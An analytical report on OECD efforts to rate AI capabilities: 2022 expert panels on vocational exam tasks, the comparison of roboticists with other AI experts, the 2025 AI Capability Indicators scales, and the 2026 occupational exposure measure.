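Almost any AI researcher was suited to rate the science questions because, like the reading test, they were mostly text. Every expert knew the main techniques for the reading test. When raters know much the same facts, another rater adds little, so a small panel is enough.

Expertise in one field of AI may not be enough to rate AI on all the questions in a single school test. *PISA-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of PISA questions that require looking at an image. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes both text and images, solved 69% of the English questions, compared with 83% on a well-known text-only benchmark. The model is no longer current, and the two tests differ in other ways besides the images. But in 2022, when leading laboratories were still developing such models, a language researcher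 who assumed that AI was as good with images as with text would probably have rated it too high.

In robotics, only a few researchers may know of a robot that shows AI can do a task. Suppose one in ten does. A panel of 12 chosen at random has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 33 has a 97% chance. A larger panel would therefore help with such a question, but averaging the answers would lose most of the benefit, because one member of a panel of 33 who answers 100% instead of 0% raises the average by only 3 points.

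## The OECD panel of robotics and other AI experts on work tasks

In July 2022, the OECD asked 12 AI researchers to rate AI on 13 tasks from vocational examinations. Four were robotics experts, and the other eight knew more about AI without a body, such as language and reasoning systems. Kalamova's comparison of the two groups' ratings is the OECD's most direct evidence on whether robotics expertise changes how a panel rates AI.

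The choice of experts mattered more here than in the reading study because, as Baret, Révai and colleagues point out, work tasks call for specialised knowledge in areas such as robotics.

### Thirteen tasks from trade examinations

The tasks came from exams that people take to enter an occupation or earn a certificate in it. Staneva and colleagues explain that such exams suit machines better than a reading test does. Someone who does well on a reading test can probably read other texts too, but the same cannot be assumed of an AI system. Occupational tasks such as welding are useful in themselves, whatever else the machine can do. The passing mark also provides a minimum human standard for comparison.

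| Occupation | Task | Exam | Did at least seven of the 12 experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworker | Make an assembly to specification, then measure the parts and record the results | German | Yes |
| Metalworker | Weld two pieces of sheet aluminium into a T-shaped joint | US | No |
| Cosmetologist | Perform chemical waving | US | Yes |
| Cosmetologist | Give a full manicure with a hand massage | US | No |
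| Office assistant | Evaluate customer complaints, using spreadsheets from several folders | German | No |
| Office assistant | E-mail the results and proposed solutions to a line manager | German | Yes |
| Office assistant | Create a flyer to specification | US | Yes |
| Dental assistant | Fill in a table of the groups of milk and adult teeth | German | Yes |
| Dental assistant | Name two ways to perform a sensitivity test | German | Yes |
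| Dental assistant | Prepare instruments for sterilisation | US | Yes |
| Nurse | Move a stroke patient, paralysed on the right side, from bed to wheelchair and back | US | Yes |
| Product designer | Draw proposed changes to a kitchen tool with design software | German | Yes |
| Product designer | Create a solid 3D model with design software | US | No |

The OECD mixed written and practical tasks, and short and detailed descriptions, to find out how much information raters need. The selection leaves out much physical work because entry exams are less common in farming and in elementary occupations, the group that includes cleaners and labourers. The exams also focus on occupation-specific skills. In a review of German vocational assessment that Staneva and colleagues cite, 60% of the instruments targeted these skills and only 9% targeted social ones.

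The experts had a week to complete an online survey. They rated their confidence that AI could do each task from 0% to 100%, using the same five steps and "Don't know" option as the 2021 panel on reading and mathematics. A rating of 0% meant they were quite certain AI could not do the task, and 25% meant it probably could not. They judged the result, whether or not the machine worked the way a person does, and could assume that someone had put the materials into a form that suited the machine.

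The OECD had also dropped the development limit of one year and USD 1 million that troubled the numeracy panel. The instructions, which Baret and colleagues reproduce, let the experts assume any amount of development work as long as it used established techniques. In a second question, the OECD broke each task into the steps a person would take and asked which of them AI could carry out independently.

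A week after the survey, the experts met online for three hours with two industrial-organisational psychologists, who study what jobs demand of people. Kalamova calls the method behavioural because of this discussion, but the published averages come from the survey. This helps when comparing subfields, because the roboticists had not yet had the chance to tell the others about the robots they knew.

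### Confidence in the whole tasks

The panel's mean confidence ranged from 10% for the lowest-rated task to 92% for the highest. Means this extreme require most of the experts to agree: if all 12 gave a percentage, at least seven chose 0% for the lowest-rated task and at least eight chose 100% for the highest.

The experts were much more confident about the dental assistant's tasks, two of which only test knowledge, than about tasks that need precise dexterity, such as chemical waving, which averaged 19%, and the manicure, which averaged 35%. They also gave low ratings to redesigning the kitchen tool, which involves no manual work beyond using a computer but requires the designer to combine technical knowledge with their own decisions.

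As in the reading and mathematics study, the two lowest ratings counted as No and the two highest as Yes. At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine of the 13 tasks, judging that AI could do four of them and could not fully do the other five. Kalamova describes this as full consensus, but it is only a majority, because up to five experts could have disagreed on each task. The seven-expert threshold is also fairly easy to meet. If every expert had picked one of the five percentages at random, seven or more would still have given the same Yes or No answer on about four of the 13 tasks, although nine is clearly more than that.

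The experts did not reach a majority on the weld, the manicure, the 3D model or the complaints spreadsheets. The first two are manual tasks and the last two are computer tasks, so unfamiliarity with robots can't be the only reason the experts disagreed.

Another possible reason is the way the OECD described the tasks. Most of the tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. The instructions for the 3D model did not specify the object, and the experts pointed out that a cup and a car would be very different jobs. A short description can make a task look easy by leaving out the difficult parts. But the tasks with shorter descriptions may also have been easier. The manicure had a short description and the chemical waving of hair a long one, but a manicure is probably also safer and less demanding. The OECD could have separated the two explanations by giving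 half the experts a short description and the other half a long description of the same task.

### Robotics experts compared with the others

Kalamova classed Guillaume Avrin, Anthony Cohn, Elena Messina and Tadahiro Taniguchi as the robotics experts. On average across the 13 tasks, these four were more confident in AI than the other eight experts.

The ratings of individual experts suggest caution. Avrin had the highest average in the panel, at 73%. José Hernández-Orallo, who was not in the robotics group, had the lowest, at 30%. The other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. If each expert counts equally, the mean of the robotics group must therefore lie between

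(73 + 3 × 40) / 4 ≈ 48% and (73 + 3 × 60) / 4 ≈ 63%,

and the mean of the other group between

(30 + 7 × 40) / 8 ≈ 39% and (30 + 7 × 60) / 8 ≈ 56%.

Two experts, Avrin and Hernández-Orallo, could have produced the whole difference between the groups. If the ten experts in the middle had all averaged exactly 50%, so that robotics expertise made no difference among them, the robotics group would still have averaged about 56% and the other group about 48%. Avrin's ratings would account for nearly 6 points of this gap and Hernández-Orallo's for the remaining 2.5.

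This arrangement could easily arise by chance. If someone picked four of the 12 experts at random and called them roboticists, the four would include Avrin but not Hernández-Orallo about a quarter of the time. Kalamova also warns that the robotics experts may just happen to give higher ratings. It would take many more than four robotics experts to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

The same figures limit how much the panel's make-up could have affected its overall average. The largest gap consistent with them is about 24 points, with the robotics group at 63% and the other group at 39%. Even with that gap, doubling the number of roboticists from four to eight while keeping the panel at 12 would have raised its average by only 8 points. With a gap of 8 points, the rise would have been less than 3 points.

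This applies only to the average over all 13 tasks, which is a poor guide to any one of them. A roboticist has no special knowledge of dental terminology or customer complaints, so including such tasks would dilute any effect of robotics expertise. If that expertise matters, its effect should be largest on the physical parts of the work.

### Physical and language subtasks

To look for this effect in the experts' answers about individual steps, Kalamova sorted the steps into physical ones and ones that need reasoning or language, calculated the share of experts who said AI could do each step, and averaged the shares for each task.

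The roboticists and the other AI experts both generally rated the physical steps below the reasoning and language steps. Their agreement makes it less likely that the panel as a whole rated physical work low because most of its members were unfamiliar with recent robotics.

On reasoning and language tasks, the experts thought AI could find the right dental term and write with correct grammar and spelling. They were less sure that it could document work steps or write concisely in a way that suits the reader. They thought the hardest tasks were communicating with patients, presenting new ideas and combining knowledge into a product design. These judgements predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how the panel thought than of what language models can do now.

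The robotics experts often gave slightly higher ratings than the others. They stood out in metalwork and product design, where they were confident that AI could handle a large part of the physical work. In tasks involving care of the body, both groups doubted that a robot could do the physical work of moving a paralysed patient or waving hair, but thought the physical side of a manicure was feasible.

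Kalamova suggests that the robotics experts may be more optimistic in general. Their knowledge of what robots do in factories would explain the pattern at least as well, since it would make them more confident about metalwork in particular. General optimism should have raised their ratings of nursing and hair treatment too. The experts themselves gave welding in a car plant as an example of a highly specific task that suits a robot.

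Product design is weaker evidence for this explanation. Examinees do both design tasks on a computer, and the skills Staneva and colleagues list for these tasks include spatial imagination and the use of design software but no work with tools or materials. So it is unclear what the higher ratings for the physical part of the tasks show about robots.

The robotics group was also very small, so a single roboticist changing their answer on a step would have moved the group's score on that step by 25 percentage points. The same 12 people rated both the steps and the whole tasks, so if Avrin is a generous rater, this would have raised the robotics group's scores on both. The metalwork result is a plausible sign that subfield knowledge matters, but another panel would have to repeat it to establish this.

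### Why the physical tasks were hard to rate

Both groups thought that a machine could handle the physical steps of a manicure, yet the panel's mean confidence that it could do the whole task was only 35%.

Part of the answer may be that errors build up from one step to the next, as the experts noted in their discussion. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete ten steps in a row 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent. If a metalworker drills a hole slightly off-centre, a later part may no longer fit, which makes the outcome worse than the calculation suggests. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better.

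Averaging the steps hides this problem. It also hides single obstacles, because a machine that can do nine steps out of ten scores 90% even if failing the tenth makes the other nine useless. The manicure machine of 2026 can do many steps, but it would not complete the exam task because it does not give a hand massage. A panel that rates only the steps will therefore tend to make AI look more capable than one that rates the whole task.

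The experts also had to decide whether to consider a robot's hardware, which often limits it more than its software does. One rater might say yes to a task because AI could plan the movements, while another might say no because no available robot hand could make them. The OECD gave no guidance on this, so the experts relied on what they knew about current robots. They suggested that future studies describe the state of robot hardware and rate it separately from the AI. This would especially help raters from outside robotics, who could rate the planning and leave the hardware to others.

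The setting raised a similar difficulty. The experts distinguished factories from homes, and they thought it crucial to know how much engineers would have to adapt the surroundings for the robot to succeed. They agreed that picking objects out of a cluttered space was still hard, but that a robot could handle fixed, easily grasped objects if the work did not have to be precise. The instructions allowed them to change the materials to suit the machine, but it was unclear how far they could go. For example, clamping the aluminium sheets in a fixture makes the weld much easier but removes part of the skill that the exam was meant to test.

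Some experts had a general-purpose robot in mind and others a specialised one. The general robot might fail for lack of training on the task, and the specialised one might work but cost far more than a human worker. This resembles the split over narrow and general systems in numeracy, which the OECD had hoped to avoid by using concrete tasks. These tasks removed the question of what a test score implies about other abilities, but the experts still had to decide what kind of machine to imagine.

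Safety made it harder to say what counts as success. The OECD told the experts to include techniques that researchers had demonstrated, whether or not anyone used them in practice, so a rater could reasonably ignore whether a hospital would buy the robot. But safe handling is part of the patient transfer exam. The nurse must position the patient properly and use the equipment safely, so a robot that usually gets the patient into the wheelchair but sometimes drops them has not done the task. Some of the experts who discussed contact with the human body raised safety concerns but were unfamiliar with the latest methods for controlling robots. A panel rating such tasks would benefit from someone who works on robots that touch people, since a specialist in factory robots might not be enough.

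Some tasks also require quick decisions or personal contact. The experts thought that AI might be able to weld or manufacture parts but might struggle when it had to decide quickly. The nurse must also identify the patient, introduce themselves and explain the procedure, and someone who has just had a stroke may have trouble understanding or answering. The task requires both lifting and conversation, but a roboticist may concentrate on the lifting and a language researcher on the conversation.

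Many panel members, including roboticists, struggled mainly because they did not understand what the task required, and less because they did not know what robots could do. Adding roboticists would have given the panel more knowledge of machines, but not of how people do tasks such as wrapping hair around a rod in cosmetology.

### The follow-up with 18 capabilities

In September 2022, the OECD tried to address these problems by asking experts about capabilities instead of whole tasks. Staneva explains in *Overview* that the OECD hoped experts would think less about the particular workplace and more about the general features of the technology. An AI researcher who knows nothing about nursing may still know how well robots grasp objects or understand speech.

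The OECD used nine of the 13 tasks, leaving out the written ones and those with too little detail, and provided videos and a revised analysis of each job. It took 18 categories of capability, each with three levels of performance, from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. The categories included natural language understanding, sensory perception, creativity, fine motor skills, navigation and mobility. For each task, the OECD selected the few capabilities it considered most relevant. The experts then rated the current level of AI in each capability and the level a human worker needs.

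Kalamova scored each expert's answer on a capability as 1 if the expert rated AI at or above the level required of a person, and 0 otherwise. A task's score was the percentage of capabilities scored 1, averaged over the experts.

This calculation treats every capability as equally important. Suppose an expert considered four capabilities for the patient transfer and found AI good enough at language, perception and mobility but not at controlling its strength and movement. The task would score 75% even though AI could not complete the transfer.

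The categories and levels also confused the experts. The example for the lowest level of natural language generation was web crawl results, which belong under information retrieval, another of the 18 categories. The experts saw little difference between navigation and mobility. The table of levels gives object detection, light status and temperature as examples of both basic sensory perception and basic social and emotional sensing.

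Three levels were too few for robotics. For fine motor skills, the first level covered handling large solid objects, the second covered more delicate objects such as an egg, and the third was high human dexterity. Much of the manual work in the exams takes more dexterity than picking up an egg but less than giving a manicure. The experts asked for at least five levels, particularly for manipulation, and the OECD later adopted five-level scales.

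The experts also objected to the answer "Capability not required for AI", which they could choose for each capability. Some wanted an option to say that AI did not have the capability at all. "Not required" implies that a machine could do the task another way, while lacking the capability implies that it might not be able to do the task. Kalamova left both "not required" and "Don't know" out of the calculation. If experts thought that AI lacked a capability but chose one of these answers because nothing else fitted, their judgement would not have lowered the score. Many experts answered "Don't know" to the question about AI, so the scores may be too high.

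The experts also had trouble comparing AI with people. They did not know whether "better" meant more accurate, faster or something else, and they were unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only on the specific task. Some asked whether the robot would work alone or assist a person, and whether it was a humanoid or a device built for one purpose. When a task involved social contact, some set a higher standard for the human worker, because people tend to accept limitations in a machine that they would not accept in a person.

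Overall, the experts doubted that AI met the job requirements in any broad area. It came closest in natural language understanding, in recognising known patterns and, among the physical capabilities, in mobility. It was furthest from them in social and emotional sensing and reasoning. The result for mobility suggests that "physical" is too broad a category for a rating. A robot may be able to reach a patient's bed long before it can lift the patient safely, and rating these abilities may require different specialists. But some of the 18 capabilities appeared in only one or two tasks, and Kalamova considers even the ranking of the capabilities uncertain.

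The September scores matched the July ratings for some tasks and differed for others. The differences do not show that either set was wrong, because one measured confidence that AI can do a whole task and the other measured the share of capabilities in which it is good enough. Kalamova did not compare roboticists with other experts this time, so the follow-up neither supports nor weakens the finding on metalwork.

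### Pairing an AI expert with a task specialist

After the July study, some experts suggested working with task specialists and job analysts. They wanted a short video of someone doing each task, and perhaps a person on hand to answer questions. The OECD supplied the videos but kept collaboration with specialists for a separate line of work on redesigning tasks. Experts found the videos useful for trades they did not know, although some felt the videos mostly confirmed what they already believed. A video can show how a cosmetologist holds the hair, but viewers can't ask how much longer the treatment takes on thick hair or what the cosmetologist does when the customer moves.

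Some experts then proposed pairing an AI expert with a specialist in the work, which they called a dyad. Kalamova reports this as advice on redesigning tasks for people and AI to share, and the OECD did not test it as a way of producing ratings. Still, it addresses the July panel's problem with unfamiliar trades. A nurse could tell a roboticist how much of their own weight a patient can support and what usually goes wrong. The roboticist could ask about forces and distances that the nurse would not think to mention, and they could agree on what the robot must do before either gave a rating.

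The AI expert in each pair would still have to come from the right subfield. Pairing a nurse with a language researcher would clarify the task but add no knowledge of robots. The patient transfer also involves conversation, so one AI expert might not be enough. Two pairs for each of the six occupations would require 12 AI experts, as many as the whole July panel, and 12 task specialists. With only one pair per occupation, nobody could tell whether a low rating came from the difficulty of the work or from a pessimistic pair.

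In its later plans, the OECD largely gave the two kinds of expert separate roles. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025) proposes asking job experts which level of each capability an occupation or task requires, and comparing their answers with the level AI has reached. Statistical methods and AI would extend these judgements to about 900 American occupations and tens of thousands of tasks, too many to cover with paired interviews. People from the industry, training providers and AI experts would meet only afterwards, to check scenarios of how particular tasks might change.

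The OECD's 2026 exposure measure uses the same basic approach. By that measure, current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. Dividing the work this way means that nurses don't have to judge robots and roboticists don't have to judge nursing, but both have to understand the levels in the same way. A nurse who has never worked with a robot may know exactly how to move a paralysed patient but not which level of manipulation the task requires.

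## The OECD capability scales, written by subfield teams

After the work-task studies of 2022, the OECD stopped asking one mixed panel to rate everything. It gave each broad capability, such as language or vision, to one or more experts who knew the research on it. These experts worked from published tests where any existed. In June 2025 the OECD released the result as the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales of five levels each, with full human ability at the top.

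### From rating tasks to interpreting evidence

While its panels were still rating test questions, the OECD had prepared for this change by exploring direct measures, meaning the results of tests on AI systems themselves. It commissioned experts to work out how to select good tests, sort them by capability and combine them into single indicators.

The OECD moved from rating tasks to rating capabilities partly for practical reasons. It points out that a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks but relatively few basic capabilities. Most tasks also need several capabilities at once, and a new technique may improve only one of them. A ministry cannot tell from a single rating for moving a stroke patient whether the lifting or the conversation is holding AI back.

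The change also meant that each expert writing a scale had to know only one body of research well enough to judge what its results mean, rather than something about every subfield that a task involves. Expert opinion still fills the gaps between tests and makes up a large part of some ratings.

The OECD chose human ability as the top of the scales because human ability changes little over time. Researchers retire a benchmark once AI systems master it, but a scale that ends with what people can do should stay usable for longer.

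### Nine scales and 32 authors

According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them. On every scale, level 1 describes problems AI solved long ago and level 5 describes a system that reproduces all aspects of the human ability. The table shows how many authors the OECD names for each scale, the level they gave the best AI systems of November 2024, and their main evidence.

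| Scale | Authors | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 14 | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | AI benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 2 | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | Three benchmarks, compared with more general ones |
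| Knowledge, learning and memory | 1 | 3 | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 120 applications and ratings of 32 component capabilities |
| Manipulation | 1 | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 4 | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews |

Some of these teams were very small. Manipulation had only one author, while nearly half of all the authors worked on social interaction. The OECD also thanks a 33rd expert, Ryota Kanai, who is not an author of any of the nine scales. Kanai probably worked on a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD describes in its technical volume but left out of the release.

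The language team included Yvette Graham and Swen Ribeiro, who work on language processing, and Arthur Graesser, a cognitive psychologist who developed tutoring programs that converse with students. Elena Messina, who wrote the manipulation scale, spent many years measuring robot performance at NIST, the American standards institute. Cherie Ho, Rebecca Martin, Jonathan Francis and Jean Oh wrote the scale for robotic intelligence. Oh leads a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University.

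Several of the scales' authors had served on the earlier panels. Of the four robotics experts who rated work tasks in 2022, Messina and Anthony Cohn wrote scales, and the OECD thanks the other two, Guillaume Avrin and Tadahiro Taniguchi, for reviews or advice. Ken Forbus and José Hernández-Orallo also wrote scales. Bringing back earlier panelists spared the OECD another difficult recruitment, and they knew from experience what had gone wrong with the task ratings. But the scales come partly from the same network as the task ratings they replaced, so they are not an independent check on those ratings.

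### Language, rated at level 3

Graham, Graesser and Ribeiro describe language capability along six dimensions: the kinds of meaning a system can handle, whether it works with text or speech, how many languages it covers, what knowledge it can draw on, how well it reasons, and how it learns. The requirements on all six rise with each level.

A level 1 system matches keywords in one language using hand-written rules, as in a simple web search. A level 2 system draws on a single collection of texts, produces grammatical sentences and can handle two formats, such as text and speech, in the languages with the most data. The OECD puts Apple's Siri at the low end of this level. A level 3 system reliably gets the meaning right, combines knowledge from several collections and shows some logic and social reasoning. Its developers improve it by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

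A system at level 4 also has a proper grasp of context, knowledge on the scale of the web, and command of some languages for which little text exists. At level 5, a system picks up style, tone and humour, and thinks critically about what is happening around it. It can learn any language from a small sample and keeps learning without separate rounds of training.

The language team had plenty of evidence. Researchers divide work on language into about 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering, and the team sampled half of them, looking at one or more major benchmarks for each. It rated large language models at level 3, though the OECD explains that models such as GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, were at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. They had most of the features of level 3 but reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn while in use.

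The result depends on how strictly one applies the OECD's rating rule, which has two versions. In the overview, a system must consistently and reliably have most aspects of a level. In the chapter on method, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although any one system may lack some. The stricter version would have made it easier to defend a rating of 2 for the language models of 2024, the same rating as robotics.

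The team's list of typical tasks does not resolve the question either. Dialogue appears at level 4 and automatic video description at level 5, yet ChatGPT, which can hold a dialogue, received a 3.

### Manipulation, rated at level 2

Messina measures the difficulty of a manipulation task by the movements it requires, the object, the surroundings and constraints such as a time limit. A robot's level also depends on how wide a range of these it can handle, so a machine that does one delicate job perfectly would not reach a high level.

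At level 1, a robot picks up rigid, simple objects from known positions, for example to move cereal boxes into cases. A level 2 robot can find objects anywhere within a certain area and handle various shapes and some pliable materials. It can put toy blocks from a table into a container, but it has difficulty with elastic or slippery objects and with turning an object to an exact angle.

A level 3 robot works in moderate clutter, handles shiny or slippery surfaces and can set a table. A level 4 robot can pick out a partly hidden object among many others and unload a dishwasher, although it may need a person to confirm its actions and is less efficient than a person. These two levels help fill the gap below high human dexterity that troubled the experts in 2022. A level 5 robot matches a skilled person in any environment. It can help someone dress, and it refuses tasks that are beyond its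 abilities.

This scale has much less evidence behind it than the language scale. Few benchmarks test physical manipulation, and fewer still have leaderboards that compare systems over time. Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks relevant to the lower levels and found no benchmark that fully covers level 4 or 5. The rating of 2 is based on systems such as factory robot arms, which do well-defined jobs in controlled surroundings but struggle with fragile or irregular objects elsewhere.

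The missing tests hardly affect that rating, since the question in 2024 was whether robots had reached level 3. They will matter more as robots improve, because researchers have no standard test to show that a robot has reached level 4.

### Robotic intelligence, rated at level 2

The third scale measures how well a robot acts on its own, which requires combining perception, movement, language and problem solving. Four of its six dimensions concern the task: how complex it is, how abstractly it is stated, how much social contact it involves and whether it raises ethical issues. The other two are the complexity of the surroundings and the amount of uncertainty.

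Level 1 robots, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, repeat simple actions in a setting that hardly changes. Level 2 robots carry out predefined tasks where some things vary, such as transporting medical supplies or picking fruit. A level 3 robot manages several loosely defined steps and can work with people, like a hospital robot that does both transport and cleaning. A level 4 robot handles long tasks in which one step depends on another, such as cooking with ingredients it chooses from what is available. A level 5 robot can turn a vague request into goals of its own, and it has enough common sense and social skill to assist a person with a disability at home. It also refuses to do things that are illegal or wrong.

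The team found few benchmarks for such a broad ability, though researchers hold competitions in fields such as manufacturing, space exploration and services. It combined the literature with several workshops and interviews to reach a consensus among current researchers. Of the three ratings, this one used the method closest to that of the OECD's earlier panels, except that the people consulted worked in the relevant subfield.

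The state of the art in 2024 was roughly level 2, represented by autonomous delivery robots and industrial automation systems. They did well in structured settings but could not reliably carry out multi-step tasks or collaborate with people, which level 3 requires.

### What has changed since November 2024

The teams fixed their ratings in November 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared. These are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. The OECD's experts considered an early preview of OpenAI's o1 but found it too brittle for a higher rating in problem solving. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left later models, such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition.

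Poor reasoning was one of the three weaknesses that kept language near the bottom of level 3, but the strongest language models of late 2026 reason far better than GPT-4o did. If a system had to meet only most aspects of a level, a team would have a good case for moving language to level 4. That case doesn't extend to level 5, because a model that reasons well does not necessarily keep learning while people use it.

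Robots have also improved, but the case for a higher rating is weaker. The kitchen-cleaning robots described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could carry out a multi-step task, which the best robots of 2024 could not do reliably. But they had trouble with odd shapes and surprises, and a level 3 robot is supposed to handle unknown types of object and moderate uncertainty. Because the OECD counts only robust performance, this evidence would put the robots of early 2026 between levels 2 and 3. Level 3 is probably easier to defend for robotic intelligence than for manipulation, where odd shapes are a large part of the problem.

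A low rating can be a poor guide to how much of a particular job a machine can do. The manicure machine would score poorly on a scale that gives higher ratings for range, because it does one thing in a setting built for it, yet it can take over most of a manicure. The OECD makes a similar point about factories, where robots at level 2 will still affect jobs if people can standardise the objects and surroundings.

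Advances in robotics can begin in language-model research, so the next rise in the manipulation rating may result from work outside robotics. Separate teams can easily miss this unless someone asks them to compare findings.

### Specialists who write their own scale

A specialist team knows which results are reliable and which demonstrations worked only once, and it can point to its evidence. Someone who disputes the manipulation rating can examine the 11 benchmark tasks, whereas anyone disputing the 2021 numeracy ratings could examine mainly the percentages and comments of 11 people.

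The team that gives each rating also decided what each level requires. All nine ratings were 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It placed the steps that AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. A rating therefore depends partly on how many levels the team used to cover past progress. If Messina had spread the abilities of factory robots over three levels instead of two, the same robots would have received a 3.

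Comparing levels across scales is risky. At level 5 of the metacognition scale, which covers monitoring one's own thinking, the example is an assistant that must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, judge whether the match is close enough, and e-mail the file to a colleague. At level 5 of the manipulation scale, an example is search and rescue. Today's AI systems are far closer to handling the file request than search and rescue.

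The OECD gives hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up information, as an example of inconsistency between its scales. On the knowledge scale, this problem is solved at level 5. The critical thinking needed to deal with it is also at level 5 on the language scale, but on the metacognition scale a system can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these levels in future versions. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and that some capabilities overlap.

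Even on a single scale, the same rating can describe very different systems. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both received a 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body and basic social perception but is much worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, the rating of 2 is based on specialised planning and checking programs. Language models can take in a problem stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD puts them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can handle. The nine ratings therefore don't describe any single existing system.

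In late 2024, the OECD divided its 25 reviewers from AI, psychology and education into two groups. Domain-specific reviewers assessed individual scales in their own areas of expertise, and overall reviewers evaluated how comprehensive the whole framework was. Evaluating comprehensiveness mainly means checking whether the nine scales leave out important abilities, which does not require aligning levels across scales. After the review, the OECD still listed consistency, overlap and human baselines as unfinished work.

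The levels of the nine scales would be hard to align in any case. An overall reviewer who reads all nine can notice that hallucination disappears at different levels on different scales. But judging whether setting a table is as far from full human dexterity as scoring an essay is from full human language ability requires knowledge of both fields, and even then there may be no correct answer.

Small teams also hide disagreement. The four numeracy specialists in 2022 disagreed even though they all knew the research. If the OECD had asked only one of them to write a scale and rate AI on it, the published level would have depended on which one it chose, and readers would not have known. Messina's reviewers offered some protection, but a reviewer who sees a finished rating may be more likely to accept it than someone who starts from the evidence.

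The vision team had a better safeguard because it used two separate kinds of evidence. It sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each one on the scale. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and only three reached level 4. The team then assessed 32 component capabilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, by combining its own reading of the literature with a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. Both approaches pointed to level 3 as the highest level with robust performance. Using both makes the rating less dependent on the opinions of three people, though it cannot show that the team drew the lines between levels in the right places.

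### Using the scales to compare occupations

The differences between scales matter more when someone does arithmetic with the levels. The OECD's May 2026 exposure measure summarises the differences between AI's levels and an occupation's requirements in an AI Capability Gap index. A lower value means AI is closer to meeting the requirements. The OECD wants the measure to help with planning for the next five to ten years.

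In a 2025 example, the OECD compared AI's capabilities with the demands of one part of a teacher's job, adapting methods and materials to students' needs. It tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. With AI at levels 3, 2 and 2 respectively, the gaps are 2, 3 and 2, or 7 in total.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the lowest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Production and kitchen work rank surprisingly high, given that AI is rated only 2 for manipulation. The likely reason is that these jobs require less of the other capabilities. Suppose that a kitchen job needs level 4 in manipulation and that AI already meets every other requirement. If the index simply adds up the gaps, the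 job scores 2 and looks far more exposed than the teacher's task, even though a robot that cannot handle the food cannot do the job.

Adding up gaps also assumes that one level of manipulation is worth the same as one level of language, which the teams never established. If the OECD redrew a single scale, some occupations could change places in the ranking without any change in AI or the work. Results for each domain are safer to use than the total. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker, who may both count as highly exposed but face different systems. The OECD also stresses that the measure does not predict automation or job losses, since these depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

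Each occupation also had to be rated for the levels it needs. The 2025 plan was to combine job experts' ratings with AI and statistical estimates to cover the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, an American database of jobs. It is unclear from the OECD's summary of the finished measure whether job experts, an AI model or both supplied the ratings. The difference matters most for manual work, because an AI model that knows an occupation only from a written description could miss the same things the 2022 experts missed, such as the effect of hair type on a chemical wave.

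It is also unclear how recent the AI ratings in the comparison are. If the OECD used the November 2024 ratings, they were 18 months old when the measure came out, and the measure probably overstated the gaps for language-heavy occupations.

### The planned update and the monthly survey

The OECD planned the first update of the scales for the beginning of 2026. Its staff would follow results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, look for new benchmarks and have the OECD's network of experts check the conclusions. In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version. It listed keeping them up to date and linking them to job tasks and skills as the two priorities for the year.

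The second priority produced visible results first. The OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), a conference session on 1 April, was scheduled to introduce a database of occupations, and the exposure measure followed in May. In mid-2026 the OECD featured the measure on its project page but did not mention revised scales there, so the November 2024 ratings appear to have still been the latest.

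The OECD also planned a monthly expert survey to cover what public benchmarks miss and to pick up early signs of progress on capabilities that had been too difficult for AI. It modeled the survey on a University of Chicago panel in which economists say whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. The OECD intended to recruit AI experts in 2025 and start the survey in 2026. Neither its call for evidence nor its project page mentions the survey or names any panel members, so the survey had probably not started by mid-2026.

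If it does start, the mix of subfields will matter again. The benchmarks are thinnest for robots and social interaction, so many of the statements should concern these areas. A panel of mostly language and reasoning researchers, like the one that rated reading and mathematics in 2021, would spend much of its time answering questions outside its field.

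## Surveys that compare AI researchers, roboticists and the public

The OECD compared four roboticists with eight other AI experts, too few to settle whether subfields differ. Surveys reach far more researchers, and one from 2017 included 101 from robotics. But these surveys mostly ask for forecasts, while the OECD asked what AI could already do. Knowing what robots can do today may not make someone a good judge of what they will do in 20 years.

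### The Oxford workshop and its 70 occupations

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within about two decades. Their estimate started from the judgement of a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers, who met at the university's engineering department and classified 70 occupations from the O*NET database as at risk or not (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The group labelled only occupations they felt confident about, and judged 37 of the 70 to be at risk. Walsh mentions no roboticists in the group, although Frey and Osborne counted complex perception and manipulation among the three main barriers to automation, along with creativity and social intelligence.
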